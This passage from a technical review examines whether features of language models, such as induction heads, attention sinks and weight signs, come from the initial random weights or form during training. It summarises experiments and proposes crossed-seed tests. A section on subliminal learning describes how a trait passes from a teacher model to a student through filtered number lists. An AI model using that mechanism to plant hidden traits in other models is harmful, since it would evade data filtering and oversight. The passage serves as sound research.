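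Fittschen and colleagues studied a more realistic model, with 127 million parameters and 144 heads. Their main subject was pre-pretraining, a short first stage of training on a separate text collection. Before the main training on English, they replaced the embeddings and the output matrix with new random ones, so only the layers between them, the body, carried over.

They then trained the same body three times on English to see where the heads would form. To score the heads, they fed the model 128 random tokens and then the same tokens again. A head counted as an induction head if, on average, more than 0.3 of its attention went to the token after the current token's first occurrence. It counted as a previous-token head if more than 0.5 went to the token just before. The overlap between two runs is the number of heads that qualify in both, divided by the number that qualify in at least one.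 The table gives averages over the three pairs of runs, with the correlation between the scores of all 144 heads.

| Body at the start of the English training | Induction heads: overlap | Induction heads: correlation | Previous-token heads: overlap | Previous-token heads: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Trained on sequences of brackets | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
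| Trained on part-of-speech tags | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Trained on English | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.92 |

The three runs that started from the random body produced 12 induction heads, none of which appeared in more than one run. Fittschen and colleagues conclude that neither the architecture nor the initialisation determines where these heads form, but the comparison doesn't support a claim that strong.

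The runs shared only part of their initialisation. Each had new random embeddings, a new data order and a new tokenizer. A head's initial attention depends on the embeddings as well as on its own weights. If e₁ and e₂ are the embeddings of two tokens, a first-layer head scores their match as e₁ W_Q W_Kᵀ e₂, ignoring normalisation and position. New embeddings therefore give every head new initial preferences, and a head that was slightly ahead with one set of embeddings may be behind with another.

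However, the English-trained body went through the same changes, and its induction heads were still in nearly the same places every time. New embeddings and a new data order evidently don't move a working circuit. Any influence the random body has on where the heads form must be much weaker than the trained body's.

Three runs with about four induction heads each are too few to rule out a weak influence of the initial body on where the heads form. If the heads were scattered at random, two runs would share 4 × 4 / 144 ≈ 0.11 heads on average, and about 71% of the time none of the three pairs of runs would share a head. Even if the initial body tripled the expected overlap, this would still happen more than a third of the time. The correlation of 0.01 probably adds little, because when a few heads have high scores and the rest are near zero, the correlation depends mainly on whether the high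 scores coincide.

The previous-token heads are a partial exception to the conclusion. If two runs with four such heads each shared one, their overlap would be 0.14, while the number of shared heads expected by chance would be only 0.11. The random body may therefore have influenced them somewhat. But previous-token heads may also tend to form in early layers whatever the initial weights. If all of them formed within three layers, or 36 heads, the number expected by chance would rise to 0.44 per pair of runs. Comparing runs that start from different random bodies would help distinguish these explanations.

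Architecture affects the depth at which induction heads form. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) found them in the last layer of small attention-only models, but mostly in the first half of models with 24 or 40 layers. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) also places them in the early to middle layers. In the test of location, fewer than 144 heads are therefore plausible, and the overlap expected by chance is somewhat larger than 0.11.

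The body trained on brackets had no induction heads, but one of its previous-token heads reappeared in all three English runs. The induction heads still formed in 19 different places, so a previous-token head in a fixed position was evidently not enough to determine which later heads would use its output.

### Grafted and hand-built circuits

A body already trained on English gives the model a head start. After another 10 million words, its perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) was 45% lower than that of a model with a random body. To find out which parts were responsible, Fittschen and colleagues copied components from the English-trained body into a random one. They also replaced the same components of the trained body with random weights. The table shows how much of the head start remained after 30 million words of English.

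| Components | Copied into a random body | Made random in the trained body |
|---|---|---|
| First layer and the circuit's six heads | 79% | 6% |
| First layer and six random heads from the same layers | 37% | 28% |
| First layer only | 14% | 30% |
| The circuit's six heads only | 15% | 59% |

The six heads are two previous-token heads and four induction heads. Copied alone, the six heads recover 15% of the benefit and the first layer recovers 14%, but copied together they recover 79%. This is direct evidence that the circuit's parts depend on one another. The copied parts make up 7.7% of the model's parameters, so they could in principle contain knowledge of English as well as the circuit.

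To rule this out, the team wrote the circuit into random weights by hand. They used measurements from the trained body, such as how strongly each head responds to position, but copied no weights. The hand-built induction heads scored between 0.74 and 0.81 before any training. After 30 million words of training, the median perplexity was 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the full English-trained body and 88.4 for a random one. The hand-built circuit therefore recovered 102% of the trained body's head start. Its induction heads stayed where the team had put them during training.

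These experiments show that working circuits persist through training. A working circuit can lower the loss early in training, so gradient descent favours keeping it. In a randomly initialised model, no head functions as an induction head. The heads score about 0.006 on the same test, close to the 0.008 expected from spreading attention evenly over 128 tokens. Selecting which of these 144 heads will become an induction head is a different process from keeping one that already works.

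The hand-built circuit shows that a large enough difference in the starting weights can fix where the heads form. Ding and colleagues got a similar result when they enlarged one frequency. Ordinary random differences also mattered for frequencies, but nobody has shown that they matter for the heads of a language model.

The head start also almost disappears with more training. The model with the random body formed its own induction heads between 15 and 30 million words into training, and by 300 million words the English-trained body was only about 1% ahead. So the initial weights have little effect on whether a model of this kind forms induction heads, but they may still affect where and when the heads form.

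### Equal accuracy with different numbers of heads

Training runs can also differ in how many heads share a task. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, examined ten runs of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. In one task, the model had to work out who receives an object in a sentence with two names. They took two prompts with different answers and replaced the outputs of chosen heads on the first prompt with those from the second. If the model then preferred the second prompt's answer, those heads carried the information. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if the swap had this effect for more than 90% of 1,000 pairs of prompts.

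All ten runs were between 91% and 99% accurate. One head was sufficient in two runs, four runs needed two heads, and three runs needed three heads. In the last run, no pair was sufficient, and the smallest sufficient set the search found had five heads. The best single head carried the answer for 99.4% of the prompts in one run and 23.6% in another.

The heads responsible for a skill also changed during training. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards. Over the same period, the share of prompts for which the best single head was enough fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. The smallest sufficient set they found grew from one head to five, changing size twelve times. Some of these changes may be small, because a set that goes from 91% to 89% no longer counts as sufficient, but the fall from 93% to 29% is too large to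 explain this way. Even a perfect prediction of which head first acquires a skill could therefore fail to identify the heads that perform it at the end of training.

Data order also varies between these runs, so the initial weights may not be the cause. Comparing the positions of heads across such runs would not identify the cause, because heads in the same layer are interchangeable. Swapping all the weights of two heads leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Even if the initial weights completely determined which head becomes an induction head, it could be head 3 with one weight seed and head 9 with another.

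Heads with the same number in different random networks do not correspond, so variation in head positions between such networks is not evidence against an influence of the initial weights. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), every run of a small model has at least one previous-token head and one induction head, but how many there are and their positions differ between runs. This is good evidence that training reliably produces both kinds of head. The test by Fittschen and colleagues avoids the numbering problem because all three runs start from the same body.

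Another solution is to match heads by what they attend to. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) compared each head's attention patterns with those of every head in the same layer of another run. In a model with eight layers, the average similarity of the best match was 1.0 in the first layer and fell to about 0.70 in the fifth. When matches could come from any layer, most of the best matches still came from a similar depth. Training thus tends to produce the same kinds of head at similar depths, but the middle layers vary more from run to run.

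### Regular averages and irregular moments

The timing of these circuits is regular in some respects. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that heads that attend to the previous token tend to appear around step 1,000 in every Pythia run. Van der Wal and colleagues found that information about grammar and meaning also becomes easier to read from the activations around then, whatever the seed. The general timing must therefore depend largely on what these runs have in common, such as the kind of text and the learning rate schedule.

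Individual skills are less predictable. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied ten runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model saw a string of tokens, then the same string without its last token, and had to predict the missing token. The skill counted as present from the first checkpoint where the model ranked the correct token as most likely. That checkpoint varied widely between runs of the same size. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes acquired the skill, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also acquired it earlier on average.

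The probability of the right token jumped abruptly, at the same time as the attention patterns of several heads changed. To test whether the new patterns explained the jump, Baherwani and colleagues copied them from the first checkpoint with the skill into the checkpoint before it. Doing this for the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the missing performance, so the rest of the earlier network could evidently already use these patterns. But the earlier checkpoint was often only 1,000 steps earlier in training, so the test does not show that the heads had any special tendency at step 0.

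Baherwani and colleagues attribute the random timing to initialisation, but these runs also differ in data order. Some of the variation may also come from the choice of example, because the same model learned to complete different strings at different times. The team thinks the model may learn how to copy separately from when to copy. The point in training at which it learns to complete a single string is therefore not quite the point at which a copying circuit formed.

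In artificial tasks, where the right attention pattern is known, adding heads lowered the final loss. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head has an independent chance of learning the pattern. If that chance is 5% within some number of steps, the chance that at least one head learns it is 34% with 8 heads and 81% with 32. This could explain why larger models learn sooner, but it is consistent with both selection and formation, because a head's chance could depend on its initial weights or on what happens to it during training.

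The toy equation suggests that initial weights could shift the timing somewhat. Under du/dt = u², a circuit that starts at 0.10 becomes very large near t = 10, and one that starts at 0.11 does so near t = 9.1, so a 10% stronger start brings the change forward by about 10%. The data can also shift the timing. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, using more kinds of character delayed the matching step, and using more labels delayed the copying step.

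### Formation or a small initial lead?

No one has predicted from measurements at step 0 which heads of a language model will become induction heads. Their location therefore counts as a case of formation for now, though the search for predictors has hardly begun. Because the initial weights are known exactly, any difference between two heads can be measured. It is harder to know which quantity to calculate from the weights, and whether its effect is strong enough to outlast the other influences on training.

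Measuring heads one at a time may be the wrong approach. The pre-cached gradient reaches a previous-token head through the later heads that read its output, so an initial advantage could belong to a pair of heads whose weights happen to fit together. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 9,504 pairs in which one head comes before the other. A common measure of how well two heads fit together is

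‖W_O W_K‖ / (‖W_O‖ · ‖W_K‖)

where W_O is the matrix with which the first head writes to the stream and W_K the one with which the second computes its keys. Singh and colleagues calculated this for their trained network. It picked out the most important connections, but was otherwise much harder to interpret than switching heads off. At step 0, where no pair has learned to work together, the signal would presumably be weaker still.

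A head's lead at step 0 may also disappear before it matters, as a neuron's can. In the model that Fittschen and colleagues trained from a random body, induction heads formed after roughly 1,300 to 2,600 steps. By then, training had changed the embeddings, the first layer and probably the previous-token heads. The heads that become induction heads may therefore be those that gained a small lead early in training, rather than those that had one in the random weights.

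This seems the most plausible account for language models, though nobody has tested it directly. The main evidence against it is the race in the small transformer, where the data order made little difference. But all the training examples in that task have the same form, so one order is much like another. In ordinary text, the batches of the first thousand steps differ more, so they are more likely to change which head is ahead.

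## Traces of the initial weights that survive training

Even if training erases every head's initial lead, the trained network may still carry measurable traces of its initial random weights. A trace can be any quantity that depends on the weight seed, whereas a persistent feature must be readable both at step 0 and after training.

For example, suppose all models trained from one weight seed have slightly larger values on the 300th coordinate of the residual stream than models from other seeds. That coordinate would help identify the seed, but it might not correspond to any property of the text, and removing the difference might not change any prediction. A trace is evidence about features only if it has an interpretable activation pattern, and it matters to the network only if it has a causal role in some task.

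### Favourite tokens at step 0

Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, gave 2,000 sequences of random tokens to an untrained GPT-2-style model with 12 layers and recorded the most likely next token for each. The most common prediction came up 58.5 times as often as it would if the model picked tokens at random from its vocabulary of about 50,000. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, one token was the top prediction for 10.2% of the sequences. When the team kept the embeddings and the output matrix but redrew the random weights of the layers in between, a different token became the most common prediction.

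The effect was much weaker in a small LLaMA-style model, although Li and colleagues call it robust across architectures. The token this model predicted most often was its top prediction for only 0.06% to 0.09% of the sequences. With the seed fixed, that token changed with sequence length, whereas each large GPT-2-style model predicted the same token most often at all three lengths.

At step 0 the rows of the output matrix are random and about equally long, so a consistent favourite token suggests that the last layer's activations have something in common. Li and colleagues confirmed this in the GPT-2-style model, where the last activations of different random sequences had an average cosine similarity of 0.46. The average was 0.25 in a model without attention and about 0.0001 in one without MLP layers. In 76 of 100 random models, the token that best matched the shared direction was also the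 favourite.

The MLP layers create the shared direction because their activation functions are asymmetric. A ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, so its average is above zero. If its input is normally distributed with standard deviation s, the average activation is s/√(2π) and the average squared activation is s²/2. For two unrelated inputs, the expected cosine similarity across many such neurons is therefore

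(s²/2π) / (s²/2) = 1/π ≈ 0.32

The layer's random output weights turn these positive averages into a single direction that depends on the seed. In a simplified MLP layer, Li and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.31. A symmetric activation function such as tanh gives positive and negative values equally often, and the similarity stays at zero.

Attention then strengthens the effect. A random head attends almost equally to all the tokens it can see, so it roughly averages their vectors. The average keeps the part that the vectors share, while the unrelated parts largely cancel. For sequences of T tokens, the similarity becomes

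(1/π) / (1/π + (1 − 1/π)/T) = T / (T + π − 1)

With 128 tokens this is 0.98, and the measurement agreed. Adding a second MLP layer instead raised the similarity only to 0.49.

These simplified layers replace their input, while the residual stream of a real transformer preserves more of the differences between sequences. This helps explain why the full model reached only 0.46. Normalisation has the opposite effect. GPT-2's activation function, GELU, is nearly symmetric for inputs close to zero, but normalisation spreads the inputs widely enough for its asymmetry to matter.

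The shared direction is present for every input, so it has no activation pattern and isn't a feature. A constant vector can still be useful. In the English-trained model that Fittschen and colleagues studied, the previous-token heads depended on one from the first MLP layer. But nobody has shown that such a vector develops from the shared direction present at step 0.

### Identifying a model's weight seed

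Li and colleagues also developed a test called SeedPrint, which checks whether two models come from the same initial weights. It has four steps:

1. Give both models the same sequences of random vectors in place of token embeddings.
2. Average each coordinate of the final hidden state over all the sequences, and keep the coordinates that are among the highest in both models.
3. For each of these coordinates, calculate how similarly the two models rank the sequences. The measure is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of sequences that both models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.
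4. Test whether these correlations are higher than those from two unrelated sets of random numbers.

The team trained four LLaMA-style models on the same text of about 10 billion tokens, in the same order, so only the weight seed differed. Each row of the table compares one trained model with its own initial weights and with those of another model. A p-value below 0.01 counts as a match.

| Weight seed of the trained model | p-value against its own initial weights | p-value against another seed's initial weights |
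|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.00000002 | 0.39 |
| 123 | 0.000007 | 0.43 |
| 1000 | 0.0006 | 0.39 |
| 2000 | 0.0000000004 | 0.035 |

The test was right in all eight comparisons. This is good evidence that something specific to the initial weights survives this much training. The inputs are random vectors, so the token features that every random transformer has cannot explain the match.

However, the surviving effect can be small even when the p-value is low. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the method, followed the probabilities of individual tokens through training and found an average rank correlation of about 0.006 with the untrained model. A correlation this small accounts for less than 0.01% of the variation. With 10,000 sequences, a single token's correlation would typically be about that far from zero by chance alone, so the method has to combine many tokens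 or coordinates to detect anything.

(The two papers print identical p-values for the hidden states but describe the second step differently. Tong and colleagues select the lowest coordinates, not the highest.)

Li and colleagues' test shows that a faint similarity survives training in how some coordinates vary from one random input to another. They conclude that the extreme token preference persists during training, but the test doesn't measure that preference. It correlates values across sequences, and adding the same constant to every value doesn't change a correlation. The shared direction that produces the favourite token is such a constant, so it can influence which coordinates the test selects but not the correlations themselves.

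The test also linked Llama 2 7B to models fine-tuned from it, including Code Llama after 500 billion more tokens of training (p = 0.002). Both models contain what Llama 2 had already learned, so the match shows common ancestry but not that any trace of the initial weights survived.

SeedPrint finds a trace without an interpretable activation pattern. Nobody has related the surviving variation to a property of real text or removed it to see whether the model's predictions get worse.

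### Attention sinks and the first position

In many trained language models, some heads give much of their attention to the first token, whatever that token is. This is called an attention sink. A common explanation is that a head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. Li and colleagues propose that sinks also originate partly at step 0, before any training.

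A random head's output at position i is roughly the average of i unrelated value vectors. If each has variance σ², the output has variance

Var(oᵢ) ≈ σ² / i

The first token can attend only to itself, so its output keeps the full variance. At position 100, the variance is a hundredth of that. Measurements in a random attention layer matched this formula almost exactly. Li and colleagues suggest that the first token therefore stands out from the start, and that the model learns during training to use it as a stable reference point.

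To test this, they trained LLaMA-style models with a correction that makes the variance equal at all positions. One version multiplies a head's output at position i by √i, and the other by √(i/T), where T is the maximum length of 2,048 tokens. After 200,000 steps, they counted the heads that gave the first token more than a quarter of their attention on average. The second version reduced the share of such heads to nearly zero at all lengths from 32 to 512 tokens, and the first reduced it substantially.

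| Model | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Perplexity on C4 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 21.33 | 30.36 |
| Output multiplied by √i | 21.95 | 28.70 |
| Output multiplied by √(i/T) | 21.02 | 30.48 |

The corrected models predicted text about as well as the ordinary one, so this model evidently did not need sinks. The experiment is good evidence that the scaling of attention outputs affects whether sinks form. It's weaker evidence that the variance at step 0 causes them, because the correction changes the architecture rather than the random weights, and it stays in place during and after training.

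The difference between the two corrections also suggests that the initial variance does not fully explain the sinks. The corrections differ only by the constant factor √T, so they equalise the positions equally well, but one removed the sinks more completely. The more effective one also shrinks the outputs of heads at early positions, by half at position 512 and by more before that. A head whose output is not useful then does less harm, and may have less need for a sink. Applying the correction at step 0 and phasing it out early in training would distinguish between these explanations.

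Unlike the SeedPrint trace, a sink has a clear activation pattern and can have a causal role, since some methods for processing long texts fail if they discard the first tokens. But it isn't present at step 0, when heads attend almost evenly. The unusual variance of the first position is at most a precursor. That variance is also the same for every weight seed, so it comes from the architecture and can't explain differences between runs.

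### Most weights keep their signs

The signs of the weights are a much larger trace. Sakai and Ichikawa (2026), in *Sign Lock-In*, studied them because signs limit how far engineers can compress a model. They trained a 12-block transformer on an artificial next-token task for 5,000 steps and counted the weights whose signs differed from their initial ones. If the final signs were unrelated to the initial ones, half would differ. The share that differed rose early in training but typically stayed well below half.

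Their explanation is that a weight can change sign only by crossing zero. Each training step is small, so a weight that starts well away from zero has to drift a long way first, and most never do. Let h be the probability that a weight comes close to zero at all, and g an upper limit on the probability that it returns there after moving away again. If single steps are too small to jump across the region around zero, then

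P(at least k sign changes) ≤ h · g^(k−1)

With h = 0.2 and g = 0.1, for instance, at most 20% of weights change sign once and at most 2% do so twice. The count excludes small fluctuations around zero.

Sakai and Ichikawa estimated h and g in models with 31 million to 12.9 billion parameters, and both fell as the models grew. Larger models therefore changed fewer signs, but these runs lasted only 1,000 steps, with a single sequence of 64 characters per step. Weights have far more opportunity to cross zero during full pretraining.

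Most weights can keep their signs even when training moves them a long way. If training moves a weight vector by its own initial length in an unrelated direction, the vector turns by 45 degrees and only about a quarter of its signs change. Sign persistence is compatible with the large movements measured in language models, and does not imply the lazy regime.

A neuron's weights can keep most of their initial signs even when training gives the neuron a new feature. Suppose a neuron in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model has 768 random input weights with a total length of 1, and training adds a component of length 0.5 along a newly formed plural-noun direction. The cosine similarity between the neuron's weights and that direction rises from a typical random value of 0.04 to about 0.45. The neuron now responds strongly to plural nouns, but about 85% of its weights still have their initial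 signs.

The sign of a single weight has no activation pattern, because a neuron's response depends on all of its input weights. The trained signs also look random as a group. Sakai and Ichikawa compared blocks of signs from three pretrained models, including the language model TinyLlama, with blocks of signs chosen by coin flip. The two had almost the same distribution of singular values, which measure how much simple structure a matrix has.

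Another of their experiments suggests that the particular signs matter little. They gave a small character-level model a highly regular sign pattern before training and added a penalty that kept weights away from zero. Sign changes became very rare, and perplexity rose by only about one point. The network could evidently learn the task by adjusting the sizes of its weights, even though the researchers had chosen the signs for convenience.

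Networks that have lost most of their weights may depend more on sign changes. *Sign-In to the Lottery* (2025) identifies the ability to flip signs during training as crucial for finding good combinations of weights and masks. A sparse network has fewer weights to compensate for a weight with the wrong sign. Sakai and Ichikawa did not analyse how the signs affect a network's representations, so their results leave open whether some of the signs that persist help determine which features form.

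### How quickly training forgets the initial scale

How long the initial weights matter also depends on the training method. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image networks (ResNets) on CIFAR-10 and varied the scale of the initial weights from 0.1 to 2.5, using ten seeds for most settings. They measured memory as the gap between the best and worst average test accuracy across these scales. The table shows this gap for a nine-layer network trained in batches of 128 images.

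| Training method | Gap in test accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent, learning rate 0.001 | 26.5 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 |
| AdamW, learning rate 0.001 | 4.7 |
| Plain gradient descent, learning rate 0.01, with a strong penalty on large weights | 0.3 |
| Well-tuned gradient descent with momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images | 0.0 |

In the first row, every scale led to more than 99.5% accuracy on the training images, so the differences appeared only on new images. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs barely changed the gap. The initial scale can therefore still affect a network's performance long after the network has fit its training data almost perfectly.

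Das and colleagues argue that forgetting depends on how much certain effects accumulate, and not on the number of epochs. They propose three measures of this accumulation, where η is the learning rate at each step, b the batch size and λ the strength of weight decay:

- For the random noise in plain gradient descent, (1/b) Σ η²
- For weight decay, λ Σ η
- For optimisers like Adam, Σ η

Weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. The direct contribution of the initial weights therefore shrinks to about e^(−λΣη) of its original size. In a hypothetical run of 143,000 steps with an average learning rate of 0.0003, about 65% would remain with λ = 0.01, but only 1.4% with λ = 0.1. The initial weights can have a longer indirect influence because they also affect the updates made during training.

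Since language models usually train with Adam or AdamW, these results suggest that their training removes the effects of the initial scale fairly easily. But the experiments used image networks and did not test whether the individual random values still mattered. Two networks can reach the same accuracy from different scales and still differ in which neuron represents which feature. The initial scale clearly affected performance in the first row of the table, but it can't be a feature because it is not a property of the input.

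### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They started with two identical copies of a language model and gave one, the teacher, a trait such as a preference for owls. The teacher then produced lists of numbers, and the team filtered out anything that could refer to the trait. After training on these lists, the other copy, the student, also preferred owls.

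Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, repeated the experiment with Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 30,000 lists for each animal. The students again became more likely to name the teacher's animal when asked for a preference.

The effect depends on the teacher and student having the same starting weights, and a short calculation shows why. Let both start from θ₀, and let Δ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input x, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about ∇f(x)·Δ. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

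δ = η (∇f(x)·Δ) ∇f(x)

The part of this change that points along Δ is proportional to

δ·Δ = η (∇f(x)·Δ)² ≥ 0

The step can therefore never move the student away from the teacher's change, even if x has nothing to do with owls. A student with different weights has different gradients, so imitating the same output could move it either way along Δ. The calculation assumes small changes, so it suits brief fine-tuning better than pretraining.

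The teacher and student in the language-model experiments start from the same fully pretrained model, so these experiments don't show that anything from the random weights survived pretraining. Cloud and colleagues also ran an experiment with small networks on MNIST images, where the teacher and student shared their random initial weights. It showed that information can pass from one network to the other even when the data has no meaningful connection to that information.

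Researchers disagree about what carries the trait in language models. One proposal from 2025 is that the output matrix links unrelated tokens because it has to fit many tokens into a limited number of dimensions. Making "owl" more likely might then also make "087" more likely, and vice versa. Schrodi and colleagues found in 2026 that the transfer doesn't require such links, and that a small fraction of the tokens in the lists provides most of the signal.

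Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the signal depends on learned associations, such as the one between cats and nine lives. They added random noise to the original model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. If learned associations carried the trait, the noise should have weakened the transfer. Instead, the average change in preference was 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama.

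This supports their view that accidental connections in the weights carry much of the signal. But because the noise was new, the result does not show that the original models' accidental connections existed at step 0. They could equally have arisen during pretraining, for example from interference between features in superposition.

The trait has a causal role, since it changes the student's answers, but it comes from the teacher and not from the initial weights. The accidental connections that transmit it have no known activation pattern. Subliminal learning shows that two networks with the same starting point can share structure that affects what they learn from each other's outputs, even if nobody can describe that structure as a set of features.

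## Experiments that would separate selection from formation

Nobody has yet shown, for any feature of a language model, whether it grew from a measurable lead at step 0 or formed without one. Showing this would require testing a falsifiable prediction on models whose initial weights are known. Some tests would need dozens of new training runs, but others could use existing models.

### What each outcome predicts

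| Outcome | Activation pattern | Direction | Carrier | Predictability from step 0 | Response to intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Readable at step 0 and the same at the end | May turn | May move | The initial pattern predicts the final one | Altering the pattern at step 0 alters the final pattern |
| Change | Readable at step 0, but may widen or narrow | May turn | May move | The early feature predicts its own successor better than other features | Altering the early feature alters its successor |
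| Selection | Only weak tendencies at step 0, in several candidates | The leading candidate direction grows | The leading neuron or head wins | Better than the base rate on unseen runs | Moving the lead to another candidate moves the feature |
| Formation | Not readable at step 0 | No initial direction matches better than chance | Any suitable neuron or head may win | No better than the base rate | No more effect than an equally large random change |

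Change requires at least one of the first three properties to differ by the end of training. Tests of readability should use words that were not in the classifier's training data. These predictions apply separately to whether a model acquires a feature and to which component carries it.

### Crossing weight seeds with data seeds

A researcher can separate the effects of the two seeds by training each of several sets of initial weights on each of several data orders. In this made-up example, W1 to W3 are sets of initial weights and D1 to D3 are data orders. Each entry is the training step, in hundreds, at which a plural feature reaches half its final strength.

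| | D1 | D2 | D3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| W2 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| W3 | 13 | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| Average | 11 | 12 | 13 | 12 |

The squared differences between the nine entries and the overall average of 12 add up to 36. The row averages differ from 12 by −2, 0 and 2, and each covers three runs, so the initial weights account for 3 × (4 + 0 + 4) = 24, or 67%. The same calculation for the columns gives 6, or 17%, for the data order. The remaining 6 combines interaction, where the effect of the weights depends on the data order, and noise that would appear even if someone repeated the same run. Separating them requires at least two runs per cell.

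In a grid this small, rows and columns would each account for 25% of the variation on average even if neither seed had any effect. An F test gives a p-value of 0.04 for the weights and 0.25 for the data order, so the apparent effect of the data order could easily be chance.

The onset of a feature is a convenient measure because it doesn't depend on how the network numbers its neurons or orients its axes. Carriers are harder to compare, since neuron 210 in W1 has no counterpart in W2. But runs in the same row share their numbering, so we can measure how often two of them end with the same carrier.

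This agreement also limits how well any predictor can do. Suppose that, over many data orders, one set of initial weights leads to carrier i with probability pᵢ. Two runs then agree with probability

A = Σ pᵢ²

A predictor that knows only the initial weights does best by always naming the most likely carrier, and is then right with probability max pᵢ, which can't exceed √A. If runs in the same row agree 4% of the time (A = 0.04), no measurement of the initial weights can identify the carrier more than 20% of the time. Agreement close to chance would be the best available evidence for formation, because it would rule out even accurate predictors that nobody has thought of. High agreement would show that the initial weights fix the carrier, as selection requires, but not which property of the weights does so.

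Existing results suggest that the interaction and noise could be large. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the final loss of small language models, with five runs per condition. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two variances added, the last figure would have been about 0.0105. With five runs, each standard deviation is uncertain by about a third, so the shortfall could be chance.

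However, a larger experiment on fine-tuning found the same pattern. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) paired each data order with each set of initial weights for BERT's last layer. On a grammar task, varying only one of the two random seeds gave standard deviations in performance of 0.090 and 0.095, compared with 0.101 when both varied. Changing either seed alone was evidently enough to cause most of the variation.

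Both experiments measured performance, but equally good models can have different features. Comparing raw weights can also be misleading, because *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) found heads in a small transformer that had almost no effect on its behaviour but contributed much of the difference in weights between seeds. A crossed experiment should therefore compare activation patterns and causal effects.

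Dictionary error would add to the unexplained variation. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), fewer than 4% of SAE entries had a match in a second SAE trained on the same model with a different seed. Paulo and Belrose found matches for 30% to 42%, so each experiment needs its own estimate of this error. Redundancy is also a problem, because two runs can share most of a feature's carriers but differ in which one is strongest.

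The full five-by-five grid, with two runs per cell, would take about 50,000 hours on one A100 graphics processor at a quarter of its peak speed, or 3,500 hours if every run stopped at step 10,000. This assumes the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, or roughly 1,000 hours, per run.

### Natural fingerprints

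In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) varied initial weights and data order separately in models with a billion parameters. Each condition had three models, trained on 100 billion tokens. The researchers had the models continue the openings of up to a million web pages, and trained classifiers to tell which of the three had written a text. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

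When only the initial weights differed, a classifier that counted pieces of words told the models apart with 38.0% accuracy, and one based on a pretrained transformer did so with 39.9%. When the data order differed too, their accuracies were 44.5% and 46.1%. The classifier that counted pieces of words was more accurate when only the data order differed than when only the initial weights did.

Suzuki and colleagues suggest that the initial weights don't affect word frequencies. But word counts alone gave 38.0% when only the initial weights differed, so the weights seem to have a small effect. In longer runs, models became harder to tell apart in both conditions between 10 billion and one trillion tokens.

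These results show that each seed detectably affects what a model writes, and that more training weakens both effects. They provide little evidence about selection, because two models could write indistinguishable text and still have a plural detector in different neurons. The experiment also didn't test every combination of seeds, so it can't measure how they interact. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) likewise found substantial differences in benchmark results between 1.3-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial weights.

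### A fault in the PolyPythias runs

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that three runs in the PolyPythias release started from the same initial weights as the original 160-million-parameter model. Van der Wal and colleagues describe these runs as differing from the original only in their initial weights, which would have made them ideal for separating the effects of the weight seed from those of the data-order seed.

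The three models have new random weights at step 0, but at step 1 their weights exactly match the original model's, so something must have reset them. To check that training continued from the reset weights, Tang and colleagues used rows of the embedding matrix that belong to no token. Training only shrinks these rows, and in the finished models they still pointed in almost exactly the same direction as at step 1.

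The runs also share the original's data order. They differ from the original in the running averages of past gradients that the optimiser, Adam, keeps. After the reset, these averages still contained a gradient from the discarded weights. The effect of this difference grew during training, and by the end the three models were about as far from the original as models trained with a different data order.

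The three runs that vary only the data order share the original run's initial weights, but their data orders differ from those of the original and of the runs with new initial weights. The release therefore has no pair of 160-million-parameter runs with the same data order and different initial weights.

This affects work that relies on these runs, including *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026). The paper measured which training texts move a model towards its final weights. Literary texts had a stronger effect early in training, and science and technology texts had a stronger effect later. The pattern was broadly the same in all 18 configurations, but the three faulty runs can't show that it is independent of the initial weights. The runs that change both seeds are better evidence of that independence.

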